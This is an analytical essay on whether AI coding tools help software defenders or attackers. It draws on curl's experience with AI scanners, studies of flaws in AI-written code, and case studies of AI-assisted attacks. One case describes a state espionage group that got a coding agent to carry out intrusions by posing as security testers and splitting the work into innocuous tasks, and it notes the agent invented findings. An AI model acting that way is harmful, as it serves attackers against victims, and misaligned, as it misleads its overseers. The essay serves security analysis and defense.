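Even a strong model's findings can take hours to check. The scan of curl with Claude Mythos, the Project Glasswing model, reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of review, curl's security team accepted only one as a vulnerability, and rated it low severity. Three of the others described behavior already covered in curl's documentation, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that Mythos was not much better than earlier AI tools, but those tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the preceding months, so Mythos had fewer easy flaws to find.

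In November, OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers accepted 5 as vulnerabilities, all minor, and 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. The last had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the weakness it described. The scanner had therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but people still had to judge every one. Some of its suggested patches were nearly perfect, but most fixes still took human effort, and 11 of the 41 problems were still open when Stenberg wrote about them.

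An attacker with the same 45 findings would have had much less to do. AI tools now supply a working demonstration with many findings, and Stenberg says producing one used to be a difficult part of a reporter's job. The attacker could run the demonstrations, keep anything useful against a target and ignore the rest, without deciding which findings count as vulnerabilities or repairing any of them. But five minor flaws might have been of no use to the attacker, while curl's users got 30 fixes.

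Good demonstrations also help the maintainers. curl received the report of the serious upload flaw on September 15 through the same Anthropic service, with everything needed to reproduce it, and the security team confirmed the flaw within hours. It was only the third flaw since 2021 that curl had rated high severity. curl brought its next release forward by two weeks and published the fix on October 14, along with fixes for 21 less severe vulnerabilities.

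From October 26, curl asked people to file all low- and medium-severity reports in its public tracker, so that more people could help assess and fix them. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit those flaws, but he accepts the risk because the team can't handle the reports alone. Here the work of checking reports has directly weakened defense. Other projects, with fewer maintainers and less closely examined code, probably face a harder choice.

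### Making the check cheaper

A test suite is expensive to build, but each later check costs very little. Suppose a suite costs 1,000 units and cuts the cost of checking a patch from 60 to 5. It pays for itself after 19 patches. Coding assistants can also cut the initial cost, since mistakes in writing tests do little harm. Organizations with many changes and long-lived software gain most, while a small firm that installs other companies' patches can't spread the cost over enough of them.

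Assistants can also review changes. curl uses two AI reviewers on each proposed change, and Stenberg says they regularly catch problems and that curl's code would be worse without them. People still review every change. An AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code, in which case m, the share of errors missed, remains high even though the review costs almost nothing. After each release, outside researchers run the new curl fixes through their own models to look for omissions. This helps curl, but attackers can do the same.

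Written instructions for agents take even less work. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues studied open-source projects that adopted coding agents, comparing those that had files telling the agents about their coding rules and tools with those that didn't. Commits rose by 28% to 38% with or without the files. In projects where agents were the first AI tool, a measure of how hard code is to follow rose by 53% without the files and by 27% with them. Code that is easier to follow should be easier to check. But careful teams may be more likely both to write the files and to produce clean code, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis.

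Other checks are built into the programming language. A type checker rejects code that uses one kind of data where another belongs, such as text in place of a number. The compiler for Rust, a memory-safe language, also rejects many memory-handling errors on every build, so a reviewer no longer has to look for them.

AI has made moving old code into such languages much cheaper. In November 2026, someone published a version of curl that AI agents had rewritten in Rust in about three weeks, at a stated cost of $8,600, or roughly five cents per line of the original. Stenberg points out that the agents had unusual advantages, including thousands of existing tests, full documentation, and models trained on curl's code. During those weeks, his team made more than 200 fixes that the new version lacked.

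He also counted 14 vulnerabilities, out of the 81 that curl had confirmed in 2026 (17%), that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented. That count treats all flaws as equal. The serious upload flaw was a memory error, so the share of harm avoided may be larger than 17%.

In formal verification, a programmer writes a specification, which states precisely what the code must do, and a proof that the code does it. A small program called a proof checker then confirms each step of the proof. The proof covers every possible input, which a patch needs and no set of tests can provide. Until recently, writing proofs took so much work that the method was mostly limited to small and critical pieces of software.

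AI suits this kind of work because proof checkers take so little compute to run. If an assistant finds a valid proof once in every twenty tries, a proof costs on average 20 times as much as a single try. The checker rejects the failed tries, so they do no harm. Defenders could therefore tolerate as many failures as an attacker testing exploits on a private copy of the software. The proof would still cover only the properties in the specification, such as never writing outside a block of memory, and might miss a flaw of a different kind.

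Alenezi's review of 23 studies found support for combining language models with formal methods, ordinary testing and tools that scan code without running it. One approach it describes uses SPARK, a version of the Ada language in which programmers state what each function must do and software tries to prove that the code does it. Such combinations make sense because projects can reserve proofs for the code where a mistake would do the most harm, such as the parts that handle passwords or untrusted data.

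If proofs took less work, people would still have to decide what the software should do. In three of the five vulnerabilities in the Mythos report, the code behaved as its documentation described, but the model considered that behavior unsafe. A proof checker could have confirmed that curl matched its documentation, but curl's maintainers would still have had to decide whether the documentation was right.

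## More software, and flaws in AI-written code

Developers who work faster produce more software, and someone has to defend it. A company that builds twenty internal tools a year instead of ten gives intruders roughly twice as many new targets. Attackers' programs contain flaws too, but few people try to break into them, and an attacker can discard a program after one campaign. The extra work of defending more software therefore offsets some of the help that defenders get from coding assistants.

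### Equal effort on a fixed number of flaws

The best-known model of this contest leaves out new code. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding vulnerabilities. A system contains N of them. The attackers spend effort A and the defenders effort D, in units that each yield one discovery on average. An attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defenders have missed. If both sides search at random and neither effort exceeds N, the expected number of zero-days is

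A × (N − D) ÷ N

The table gives the result for a system with 10 flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Effort on each side | Flaws the defenders miss | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

At low effort the two sides seldom find the same flaws, so extra searching mostly gives attackers flaws that defenders have missed. At high effort defenders have found nearly all the flaws, so extra searching gives attackers less and less. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, for offensive-then-defensive. They also found it in a model of ground invasions, where a defender with too few troops leaves gaps in the line.

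Better tools for finding flaws act like extra effort, so they move both sides down the table. Whether that helps attackers or defenders in the short run depends on where each side starts. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that automated tools may find the same flaws as each other more often than human searchers do, which would favor defenders.

The model assumes that attackers' and defenders' discoveries are unrelated, that discoveries rise in proportion to effort, and that nobody adds new flaws during the period. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed their assumptions in an appendix and concluded that reasonable changes leave the basic mechanism in place. But general coding help makes the last assumption much less realistic than a bug-finding tool does, because it mainly produces new code.

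Suppose a system has 10 flaws and each side starts with an effort of 5, which gives the attackers 2.5 zero-days. If both double their effort and the system stays the same, the attackers get none. If the amount of code also doubles, raising N to 20, they get 10 × 10 ÷ 20 = 5. The attackers then have twice as many zero-days as at the start, even though the defenders have found twice as many flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe allow for this in their long-run forecast, expecting a decisive advantage for defense only if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than new ones arrive.

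### A stock of flaws

The effect of new code is easier to follow year by year. In this invented example, developers add a million lines a year with 0.5 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, or 500 new vulnerabilities. Each year defenders remove a quarter of all the vulnerabilities present, by fixing them or retiring the code. The stock stops changing when removals equal arrivals:

stock = new flaws per year ÷ share removed per year = 500 ÷ 0.25 = 2,000

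| Case | New lines a year | Flaws per 1,000 lines | Share removed a year | Stock settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 million | 0.5 | 25% | 2,000 |
| Code rises by 30% | 1.3 million | 0.5 | 25% | 2,600 |
| Code doubles | 2 million | 0.5 | 25% | 4,000 |
| Code doubles, flaw rate halves | 2 million | 0.25 | 25% | 2,000 |
| Code doubles, share removed doubles | 2 million | 0.5 | 50% | 2,000 |

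The second case matches the 30% rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues measured. Releases are a better guide than commits here because attackers can mostly reach only released software.

The stock changes slowly. If developers suddenly write twice as much code, the stock grows from 2,000 to 2,500 in the first year and to about 3,500 after five years. Figures on attacks in 2026 would therefore reflect only part of the effect of code written in 2025 and 2026.

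It is generous to assume that a team removes a constant share of flaws each year, since at a stock of 4,000 that means 1,000 fixes a year instead of 500. If a team could fix only 500 a year, however many reports arrived, its stock would grow by 500 every year and never level off. The curl maintainers, who had to refuse reports for a month, were close to that position.

More flaws don't necessarily lead to proportionally more break-ins, because many flaws are in code that no outsider can reach and attackers have limited time. But an attacker is more likely to find a convenient flaw among 4,000 than among 2,000.

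### Tests built around known weaknesses

Researchers have argued about the flaw rate of AI-written code, though not the amount of code, since the first assistants appeared. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) summarizes two influential early studies. Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot tasks in which a serious weakness was likely, and about 40% of the programs it wrote were vulnerable. Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

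Those studies tested autocomplete tools. Current agents write working code far more reliably, but the security of that code has not kept up. The most demanding recent test, *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026), removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and had agents rewrite it from a description that covered only what the software should do. Each vulnerability became three tasks: filling in a function, writing whole files, and rebuilding a large part of the project. Hidden tests checked whether the result worked and whether a known attack still succeeded.

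Six frontier agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but code that both worked and resisted the attack in only 16.4% to 25.1%, with Claude Fable 5 scoring highest. A typical failure might be a document importer that handles ordinary archives correctly but lets a specially made archive write files outside the intended folder. A user who tried it only on normal files would not notice the flaw.

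This result doesn't mean that three-quarters of all AI-written code is vulnerable, because every task covers code where the original project had a vulnerability, and Wu and colleagues favored the harder cases. The original code would have failed every security test, so the benchmark can't show whether agents do worse than people. It does show that agents, including the best models of 2026, often repeat known mistakes when nobody mentions security.

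Researchers disagree about whether newer models write more secure code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis by Wessling in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests and newer, larger models did no better. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites other tests in which newer models produced fewer vulnerabilities, though still a significant number.

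### Code in real projects

Two 2026 studies compared AI-written and human-written code from real projects and found no overall increase in security problems in the AI-written code. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests from GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Five commercial agents wrote most of them, and people wrote 4,027. He searched the added lines for risky patterns, such as passwords written into the code or database commands assembled from separate pieces of text. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's.

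The agents differed a great deal. A risky pattern appeared in 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a person's, so each one had many more chances to include a mistake. Within 90 days of accepting them, maintainers undid 6.1% of changes from OpenAI's Codex, 11.5% of people's changes and 14.5% of those from another agent, Devin.

A pattern search can't detect a missing check. If an agent leaves out the check for whether a user is allowed to delete a record, the code has no suspicious line to find. Kraishan also could not control which tasks people gave to agents, and people may have kept the sensitive ones for themselves.

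Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, looked for comments in which programmers credited an AI tool. They matched each piece of credited code with code of similar length from the same project, written before the project's first credited AI code. CodeQL, a program that scans code for likely defects without running it, gave 10.04 warnings per thousand lines for the AI-written code and 13.56 for the human code. The rates of high-risk warnings were nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.52. These rates happen to be close to the 0.5 in the stock example, although a warning is not a confirmed vulnerability.

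The averages don't show that results varied by language. AI-written code had more high-risk warnings than human code in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, but fewer in C++, Java and Python. It also needed more follow-up changes over the next 90 days. Programmers who credit an AI in a comment may be more careful than those who don't, and they had a chance to review or edit the code before it was measured. Mao and colleagues therefore measured how people and tools perform together, which is what matters for the number of flaws in released software.

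The evidence is less favorable when researchers follow whole projects over time. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) matches 518 open-source projects that adopted coding agents, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025, with similar projects that had not. It compares how each project changed after adoption with how its matches changed.

| Change after adopting agents | 401 projects with no earlier AI tool | 117 projects that already used AI code editors |
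|---|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +76.6% | −6.3% (not significant) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +17.7% | +19.0% (not significant) |
| Cognitive complexity | +34.9% | +42.9% |

Static-analysis warnings come from scanners like CodeQL and mostly concern maintainability, so an 18% rise in warnings does not mean vulnerabilities rose by 18%. Cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by about 39% on average across the two groups. The estimates control for the size of the codebase, so extra lines alone don't explain the increases. Complex code is harder to review, so more flaws may get through.

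Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that in some months before adoption, complexity and warnings already differed from those in the matched projects, so part of the rise may have other causes. The second group is also small, and its 19.0% rise in warnings could be due to chance.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reanalyzed the same projects by whether they kept written instructions for agents. Warnings, like complexity, rose more in projects without instructions (24.1%) than in projects with them (14.0%). Neither measure rose detectably in the few dozen projects with the most developed set-ups, which included reusable commands or several coordinated agents. But the projects without instructions had begun to diverge from their matches before adopting agents, so the gap in warnings is less reliable than the gap in complexity.

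Taken together, the studies of real projects suggest that AI-written code in established open-source software has roughly as many security flaws per line as human code, and is somewhat harder to maintain. If that is right, the amount of new code matters more for defenders than its quality. The gap between projects in the first column is large enough to matter, since a 76.6% rise in new code would raise the stock in the stock example from 2,000 to about 3,500 if the other figures stayed the same.

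None of these studies covers the people most likely to accept code without reading it. Beginners and small firms now build whole applications by describing what they want, and a new application with no experienced maintainer doesn't get the kind of review that Kraishan's projects had.

### Agents copy the flaws around them

Sun and colleagues found that the flaw rate depends on the stock, contrary to what the stock example has assumed so far. Coding agents read the surrounding code to learn how a project does things, and they copy its mistakes.

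Their more realistic experiment used 20 pairs of tasks from five widely used C and C++ projects. In each task, the researchers removed code that had once contained a memory-safety flaw and asked an agent to fill it in. The tasks in a pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check. Averaged over five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the share of secure answers was 35.4 percentage points lower when that code lacked the check. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 91% to 42%.

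The effect was much smaller when agents didn't need the existing code. In 96 tasks that asked for a new web service, unsafe services in neighboring folders lowered the share of correct and secure results by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with having no services there. Safe services raised it by 4.4 points.

Instructions changed the size of the effect. Telling agents to follow the project's existing style widened the gap in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points, depending on the agent. A warning about copying bugs, or a general reminder about security, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. This complicates the advice to give agents written rules, because a file that tells an agent to follow local conventions may keep the code tidy but also spread existing flaws.

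In the stock example, suppose agents add 5 copies a year for every 100 flaws already present. The stock then settles at 500 ÷ (0.25 − 0.05) = 2,500. If developers write twice as much code, the agents presumably make twice as many copies per existing flaw, and the stock settles at 1,000 ÷ (0.25 − 0.10), or about 6,700, so doubling the code would more than double the flaws. The rate of 5 per 100 is a guess. The true rate is probably lower for most projects, because Sun and colleagues chose places where similar code existed and deliberately edited that code. They also studied a single step, not years of contributions.

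Copying also makes repairs more valuable, since each flaw defenders remove is one fewer for agents to copy. Sun and colleagues advise developers to fix existing vulnerabilities before giving agents new work.

### Vulnerabilities traced to AI

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker, is one of the few attempts to count the flaws that AI has added to published software. For each published vulnerability with a known fix, it traces the flaw back through the project's history to the change that introduced it. It then looks for signs that an AI tool wrote that change, such as a line naming the tool as co-author, and uses a language model to judge whether the change really caused the flaw.

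By March 24, 2026, the tracker had linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code, 43 of them critical or high in severity. It had scanned 46,831 security advisories but could trace only the quarter or so that came with a fix, and the 78 were roughly 0.7% of those. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 such vulnerabilities for January, 15 for February and at least 35 for March. The team had found about 18 in the second half of 2025.

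The total is certainly too low, because the tracker misses tools that leave no signature, changes whose signature someone removed, and all closed-source software. The growth is harder to interpret because the amount of AI-written code grew at the same time. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, found no commits from Claude Code, GitHub Copilot's agent or Google's Jules in its December 2024 data and about 2.2 million in its October 2025 data. The number of AI-linked flaws could therefore rise even if each line had become safer.

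A single project can also substantially affect the tracker's count. Five of the ten most recent entries on its page came from OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. One of its flaws let strangers in by accepting the sender's display name as proof of identity, though anyone can change that name. In MyTube, a video application, people without an account could make themselves administrators. Kraishan's search for patterns would miss mistakes like these, in which the code doesn't properly check who is making a request.

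In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, Hanqing Zhao, one of the tracker's researchers, argues that the same mistakes appear in many projects because millions of developers use the same few models. An attacker who finds one pattern can then search thousands of repositories for it. This differs from the overlap in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, where defenders benefit because attackers and defenders find the same flaws. A flaw repeated across many programs benefits whoever finds the pattern first, but an attacker only has to exploit it, while each project has to make and release its own fix.

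Zhao also says that the vulnerabilities lead to breaches, but the tracker records only flaws. Wu and colleagues cite reports of agent-written applications that stored access keys in plain text or had broken logins, and say that attackers exploited some of them. Linking a particular breach to AI is hard because investigators usually establish which flaw the intruder used but have little reason to ask whether a person or a model wrote the code. There is good evidence that AI-written code has put exploitable flaws into real products, but much less evidence of how much damage those flaws have caused.

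The total number of published vulnerabilities can't fill this gap. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found that publication began to speed up in October 2022, before AI assistants were in wide use. Only 24 of the 100 organizations that publish the most vulnerabilities had recently sped up. A rise can also be good news, because AI is finding old flaws as well as adding new ones.

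### What could shrink the stock

Coding assistants also remove flaws. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* finds that developers give agents a disproportionate share of bug fixing and maintenance. It also finds that human bug fixes followed AI-written commits less often than chance would predict. We would expect the opposite if agents left many bugs behind, though the result may be partly because people give agents easy tasks. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) looks for security advisories where a coding agent helped with the fix, and treats this as a separate question from whether AI-written code contains weaknesses. The Georgia Tech tracker covers only weaknesses in AI-written code, so its count can't show whether agents add more flaws than they remove.

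If the amount of code doubles, defenders would have to remove flaws twice as fast to keep the number of flaws steady, and agents are not yet reliable enough to do that alone. *SecProbe* (2026) tested frontier agents on 353 tasks that required finding and repairing vulnerabilities. No combination of model and supporting software passed every check in more than 30% of the tasks. The best average score was about 76, compared with 44.5 for the unrepaired code, so many repairs were partly successful. A partly repaired vulnerability can still let an attacker in, but a developer might finish the repair faster than they could write one from scratch.

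Flaws may be easier to catch before release. When Sun and colleagues asked three agents to review vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked instead why they had written the code that way, they cited similar code elsewhere in the project 76.5% of the time. They rarely raised the problem without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about the flaw in 11.8% of its vulnerable answers, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

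An automatic review after each task might therefore be an easy improvement. If agents caught 70% of their own flaws and fixed them all correctly, the rate of new flaws in the stock example would fall from 0.5 to 0.15 per thousand lines, and the stock would settle at 1,200 even with twice as much code. If they fixed only 30% of the flaws they caught, it would settle at about 3,200. With twice as much code, agents would have to catch and correctly fix half of all new flaws to keep the stock from growing. Sun and colleagues didn't test the fixes, and their agents reviewed only code known to be vulnerable, so we don't know how many false alarms agents would raise if asked the same question about sound code.

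Agents have made it much easier to move old programs into memory-safe languages, as the Rust version of curl showed. But a rewrite is new code, which can have new flaws. At the invented rate of 0.5 flaws per thousand lines, rewriting curl's 176,000 lines would add 88 flaws. If the new language prevented 17% of them, in line with Stenberg's count, 73 would remain. The rewrite would make curl safer only if the old version still had more than 73. That is possible even for a thirty-year-old program, since curl's team confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 alone. Good tests would catch some of the new flaws, so the best candidates for rewriting are old C programs with thorough tests. Neglected programs, which probably contain the most flaws, seldom have such tests.

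Agents can also update a program's dependencies, which are the packages of other people's code that it relies on. When a package's maintainers have already fixed a flaw, the programs that use it only need the new version. In the stock example, these updates raise the share of flaws removed each year without anyone having to write a new security fix. The work is repetitive and an agent can test each update on a copy of the program, so the task tolerates mistakes fairly well. However, updates also bring in new code, which the maintainers may have written with an agent too.

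## Attacks carried out with coding assistants

Trials of coding assistants recruit ordinary programmers, so evidence about what attackers gain has to come from investigations of real attacks. Five investigations published between November 2025 and October 2026 describe what the AI did in enough detail to compare. The attackers range from a low-skilled criminal who guessed passwords to a state espionage group. None of the investigators measured the difference between what the attackers achieved and what they could have done without the assistants, so it has to be judged case by case.

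### Weak passwords on 600 firewalls

Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal, or a very small group, broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, about 15 a day. A firewall controls the traffic between an organization's network and the internet. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), the intruder got in through administrator login pages that the owners had left open to the internet, protected only by weak or reused passwords, and did not exploit any flaw in the devices.

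The intruder used commercial AI services from at least two companies. One wrote most of the tools and planned the attacks, and another gave extra advice when the intruder got stuck inside a network. AI-written scripts extracted passwords and network layouts from stolen firewall configuration files and organized them, much as an administrator's script would. Other AI-written programs surveyed victims' internal networks and displayed the results. The intruder carried out the actual break-ins with well-known free tools that professional security testers also use.

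Most of this is ordinary programming. AWS notes that so many tools, in several languages, would normally suggest a well-funded development team. But the code was poor. Its comments only repeated function names, its author had put more work into formatting than functionality, and it failed on unusual inputs. These flaws did little to hold back the intruder, who had hundreds of victims to try.

In several organizations the intruder copied the complete database of user accounts and passwords. The intruder also targeted backup servers, which ransomware groups often disable first. AWS says this may have been preparation for ransomware but does not report that any was deployed.

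The intruder's notes record repeated failures against better-maintained systems. Some targets had patched the software, some had closed the connections the attack needed, and others ran a version the exploit did not work on. The intruder concluded in the notes that one confirmed victim's most important systems were well protected. The AI's plans were technically accurate, but the intruder could not adapt them when something unexpected happened or work out why an exploit had failed, and so moved on to easier targets. The first step of the attack worked more than 600 times, and the later steps worked far less often.

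Guessing passwords on exposed login pages takes little skill, and ready-made tools for it are common, so the same person could probably have gotten into many of these firewalls without AI. Using that access would have been harder. Reading 600 configuration files by hand would take 200 hours, assuming 20 minutes each, and someone who can't debug a failed attack would have struggled to write scripts to do it. Requiring a second proof of identity at login would have stopped most of the campaign at the first step, but most businesses in the UK survey had not adopted this.

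### The South Korean bank intrusions

On September 30, 2026, South Korean financial firms began to discover a series of data thefts. In *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike traced some of them to servers where the attacker had left files open to anyone. The files included records of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and settings for ARTEX, an open-source tool for penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

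ARTEX has no AI model of its own and has to connect to one. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the attacker mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a cheap Chinese model, and also ran sessions of the coding agent Claude Code on two models from other companies, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6.

| Tool | Kind | Models | What the attacker used it for |
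|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEX | Security-specific tool | DeepSeek v4.1-flash | Probably finding flaws in the firms' websites and breaking in |
| Claude Code | General coding agent | GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 | Asking where criminals sell stolen Korean data, and writing a résumé |

Neither known use of Claude Code was for coding. Some sessions may have involved ordinary programming, such as setting up ARTEX, but the attacker seems to have had little general coding help. Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters story, says the attacker asked Claude the questions about stolen data, but Claude Code can run other companies' models, so GLM or Grok may have answered them. Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) notes that CrowdStrike's wording leaves unclear which model ran the remaining sessions.

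When Moon (2026) asked Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team, what AI had enabled this relatively unskilled attacker to do, he replied, "All of it" (*AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*). His answer covers ARTEX and the models together, so it is weak evidence about coding assistants. Meyers also blamed poor security at the firms. Several intrusions came through supporting systems, such as a loan-inquiry service for brokers and an app for employees, which he suggested the firms might not have tested as carefully as their central banking systems. By October 8, regulators had found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they reviewed, or 23% (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

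The official counts grew quickly. The earliest row comes from *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026), and the latest from *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (The Korea Times, 2026).

| Date of report | Firms | People or records |
|---|---|---|
| October 6 | At least 7 | At least 68,000 people |
| October 14 | 16 | About 100,000 records |
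| November 5 | 37 | More than 470,000 records |

The November total covers every data leak in the sector since September 30, and one attacker probably did not cause them all. Daishin Securities, which lost information on 38,490 customers, detected suspicious access on October 17, ten days after CrowdStrike published its report. Jun (2026), in *Bithumb, Mirae Asset, Daishin join growing list of cyberattack victims*, also mentions North Korean internet addresses, which the authorities said were not enough to establish who was responsible. The better figure for this case comes from the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), dated November 13, which attributes the theft of about 67,000 people's information to the ARTEX campaigns against South Korean firms.

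Accounts also differ on what leaked. In October, Park said the exposed data included names and resident registration numbers, but in November the regulator said it included neither. Thieves also took about 1 billion won ($745,000) from the firms' own funds, and the regulator did not identify the thieves.

It also isn't certain that the attacker was one unskilled person. CrowdStrike has moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. The résumé gave an age of 26 and a town in Guangdong, China, and CrowdStrike thinks those details are the attacker's own. A man who answered a phone number in CrowdStrike's report told Reuters he knew nothing about the matter. Police were still examining whether an individual or an organized group was responsible, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026).

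If the attacker was a single beginner, most of their added ability probably came from ARTEX. Automated scanners for website flaws existed long before chatbots, but their users still have to interpret the results and work out how to use a flaw to commit a theft. ARTEX can do those steps too, and the FBI says some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. The same person could probably have broken into the same firms without Claude Code.

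Experienced attackers use ARTEX too. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes an espionage group that ran it on DeepSeek and another commercial model against several high-value targets.

### A coding agent in a state espionage campaign

In a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, a general coding agent did most of the work of breaking in. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

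The operators built a framework around Claude Code that ran several copies of the agent at once, each on a small task such as testing a stolen password or sorting copied data. They told the agent they worked for a security company and were testing clients' defenses. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the agent did not see the larger plan.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on intrusion work. In one example, the agent took 1 to 4 hours to survey a target, find a flaw, write an exploit and gain a foothold, and a person spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, the agent spent 2 to 6 hours copying and analyzing a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. At those rates, one operator could in principle supervise 18 to 30 such jobs at once.

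Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the labor saved. If people still did 10% to 20% of the work at their old speed, and the agent's share took none of their time, each operator could do 5 to 10 times as much. That is far more than the 1.67 times for the hypothetical lone attacker whose assistant only speeds up coding, because the agent also did the scanning, testing and sorting.

The real gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check Claude's claims. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. If checking took another 10% of the old workload, a tenfold gain would become fivefold. A false password is easy to detect, though, because the operator can try it.

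The group wrote little malware. It relied on free security testing tools, and most of the code it wrote connected them to the agent. The resulting system worked much like ARTEX, so a general coding agent can become a security-specific tool with enough extra software.

A well-funded professional group could have attacked the same organizations without AI, but it would have needed more people or more time. The attackers' dependence on one company's service was a weakness. Their long-running activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems, and over the next ten days the company banned the accounts and warned the victims. Later operators have depended less on Anthropic's models. The security company Deepwatch describes suspected Chinese state operators who attacked targets in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan in 2026, using DeepSeek-v4-pro to reason and Claude Code to carry out commands.

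### A week's work on VoidLink

VoidLink, a set of programs for controlling compromised Linux machines, especially in cloud services, is the most direct example of what a coding assistant can do for a malware author. It has more than 30 add-ons for use after a break-in. *AI Threat Landscape Digest January February 2026* (Check Point Research, 2026) reports that the company's analysts first thought a team had spent months on VoidLink.

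The developer then left the project's files on an open server. Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concludes from them that one person probably directed the whole project, using TRAE SOLO, an AI agent built into a code editor. Work began in late November 2025, and by December 4, about a week later, the malware worked and had more than 88,000 lines of code. That is about 15 times the average in Li and colleagues' collection of Windows malware from GitHub, and more than the intrusion detection system Snort has.

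The developer started with a design document and a small existing program. The assistant turned these into a detailed plan for three teams, with coding rules and tests, and the agent then wrote the code in stages. Companies use the same method for ordinary software, as the Brazilian bank did.

The 30 weeks in the plan are an AI's estimate of how long three teams would need, and the build of December 4 was only the first working version, so comparing the two doesn't show that the assistant made the developer 30 times as fast. A better comparison is with the time it would take to write the code by hand. If one programmer finished 200 lines a day, a rate assumed for illustration, 88,000 lines would take 440 working days. Some of those lines may be unnecessary, but even a tenth of them would take 44 days.

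The bank's project offers a similar comparison for defenders. It took an eighth of the planned labor, a figure that also depends on a plan, though people wrote this one. Both projects were largely new code that a capable developer specified in advance. When analysts at Check Point Research gave VoidLink's specifications to the same editor, it produced code that resembled the original, which suggests that much of the result depended on the planning documents.

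Check Point Research regards VoidLink's developer as experienced. Such a person could have written a smaller version without AI, or a similar one over many months, so the main gain was speed. It isn't clear that the speed led to any successful attacks, since the account of VoidLink's development names no victims. By the time the first version worked, someone had also uploaded a copy to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Researchers started studying VoidLink from that copy, which gave them a chance to prepare defenses while the developer was still adding features.

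### A zero-day exploit and AI-written malware

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that its analysts believe someone developed with AI. Several criminal groups were planning to use it in a mass attack. The exploit was a script that skipped the second login check in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. Google's analysts told the tool's maker about the flaw and think they may have prevented the attack.

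Google's researchers base their view that AI was involved on the script, which had long textbook-style explanations, tidy formatting, and a severity score that the AI had apparently made up. They have high confidence that AI helped both find and exploit the flaw, and don't think the criminals used Google's own model, Gemini.

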